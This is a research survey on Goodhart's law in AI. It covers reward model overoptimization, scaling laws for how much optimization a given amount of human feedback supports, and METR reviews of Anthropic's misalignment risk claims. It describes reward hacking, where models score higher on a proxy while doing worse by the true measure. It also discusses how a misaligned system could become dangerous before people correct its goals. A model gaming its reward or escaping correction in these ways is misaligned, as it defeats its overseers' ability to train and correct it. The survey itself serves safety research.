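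*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes overoptimization as using a measure so heavily that further optimization is "ineffective or harmful." In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect for reward models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxies on its preferences, and optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and initial models, then fell. They also found that larger proxies led to higher gold scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends estimating a proxy's uncertainty, often by training several proxies, as one way to reduce overoptimization.

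Progress in AI has not made the pattern disappear. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it consistent across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects mixed evidence on the effect of size. In one comparison, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. In other experiments, more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

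Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of two answers, then had it pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new questions. Picking the best of 8,192 amounts to about 13 bits of optimization power by the proxy's ranking. With M as the number of comparisons, they found that

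largest improvement in gold score ∝ √(min(log M, K))

More optimization helps up to about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, it brings no further improvement and may do damage. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore supports only about one more bit of useful optimization. Doubling the largest improvement that 1,000 comparisons allow would take a trillion comparisons. The predicted dependence on M held up well when added noise changed about a third of the preference labels.

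These experiments show that a proxy can stop being useful after modest amounts of optimization. They don't show how much would be fatal, since the worst result in them is a poor answer. The theory behind the formula also assumes that the true values of answers are independent and follow a bell curve, so it leaves out the rare, enormous losses that matter most for extinction. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work towards a more general theory that distinguishes degrees of failure without assuming independence.

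### Safety that depends on limited capabilities

Outside evaluators can help judge how far current AI systems are from being dangerous. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned goals. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as their best guess. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or to training that gave the models good goals. They based their October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

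Their judgement is compatible with the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, because a flawed goal may do little damage in a system that can't pursue it very far. This protection lasts only while the system remains limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research and development.

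Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If the change were sudden enough, a system could go from harmless to dangerous without first causing the lesser damage that would prompt people to correct its goal.
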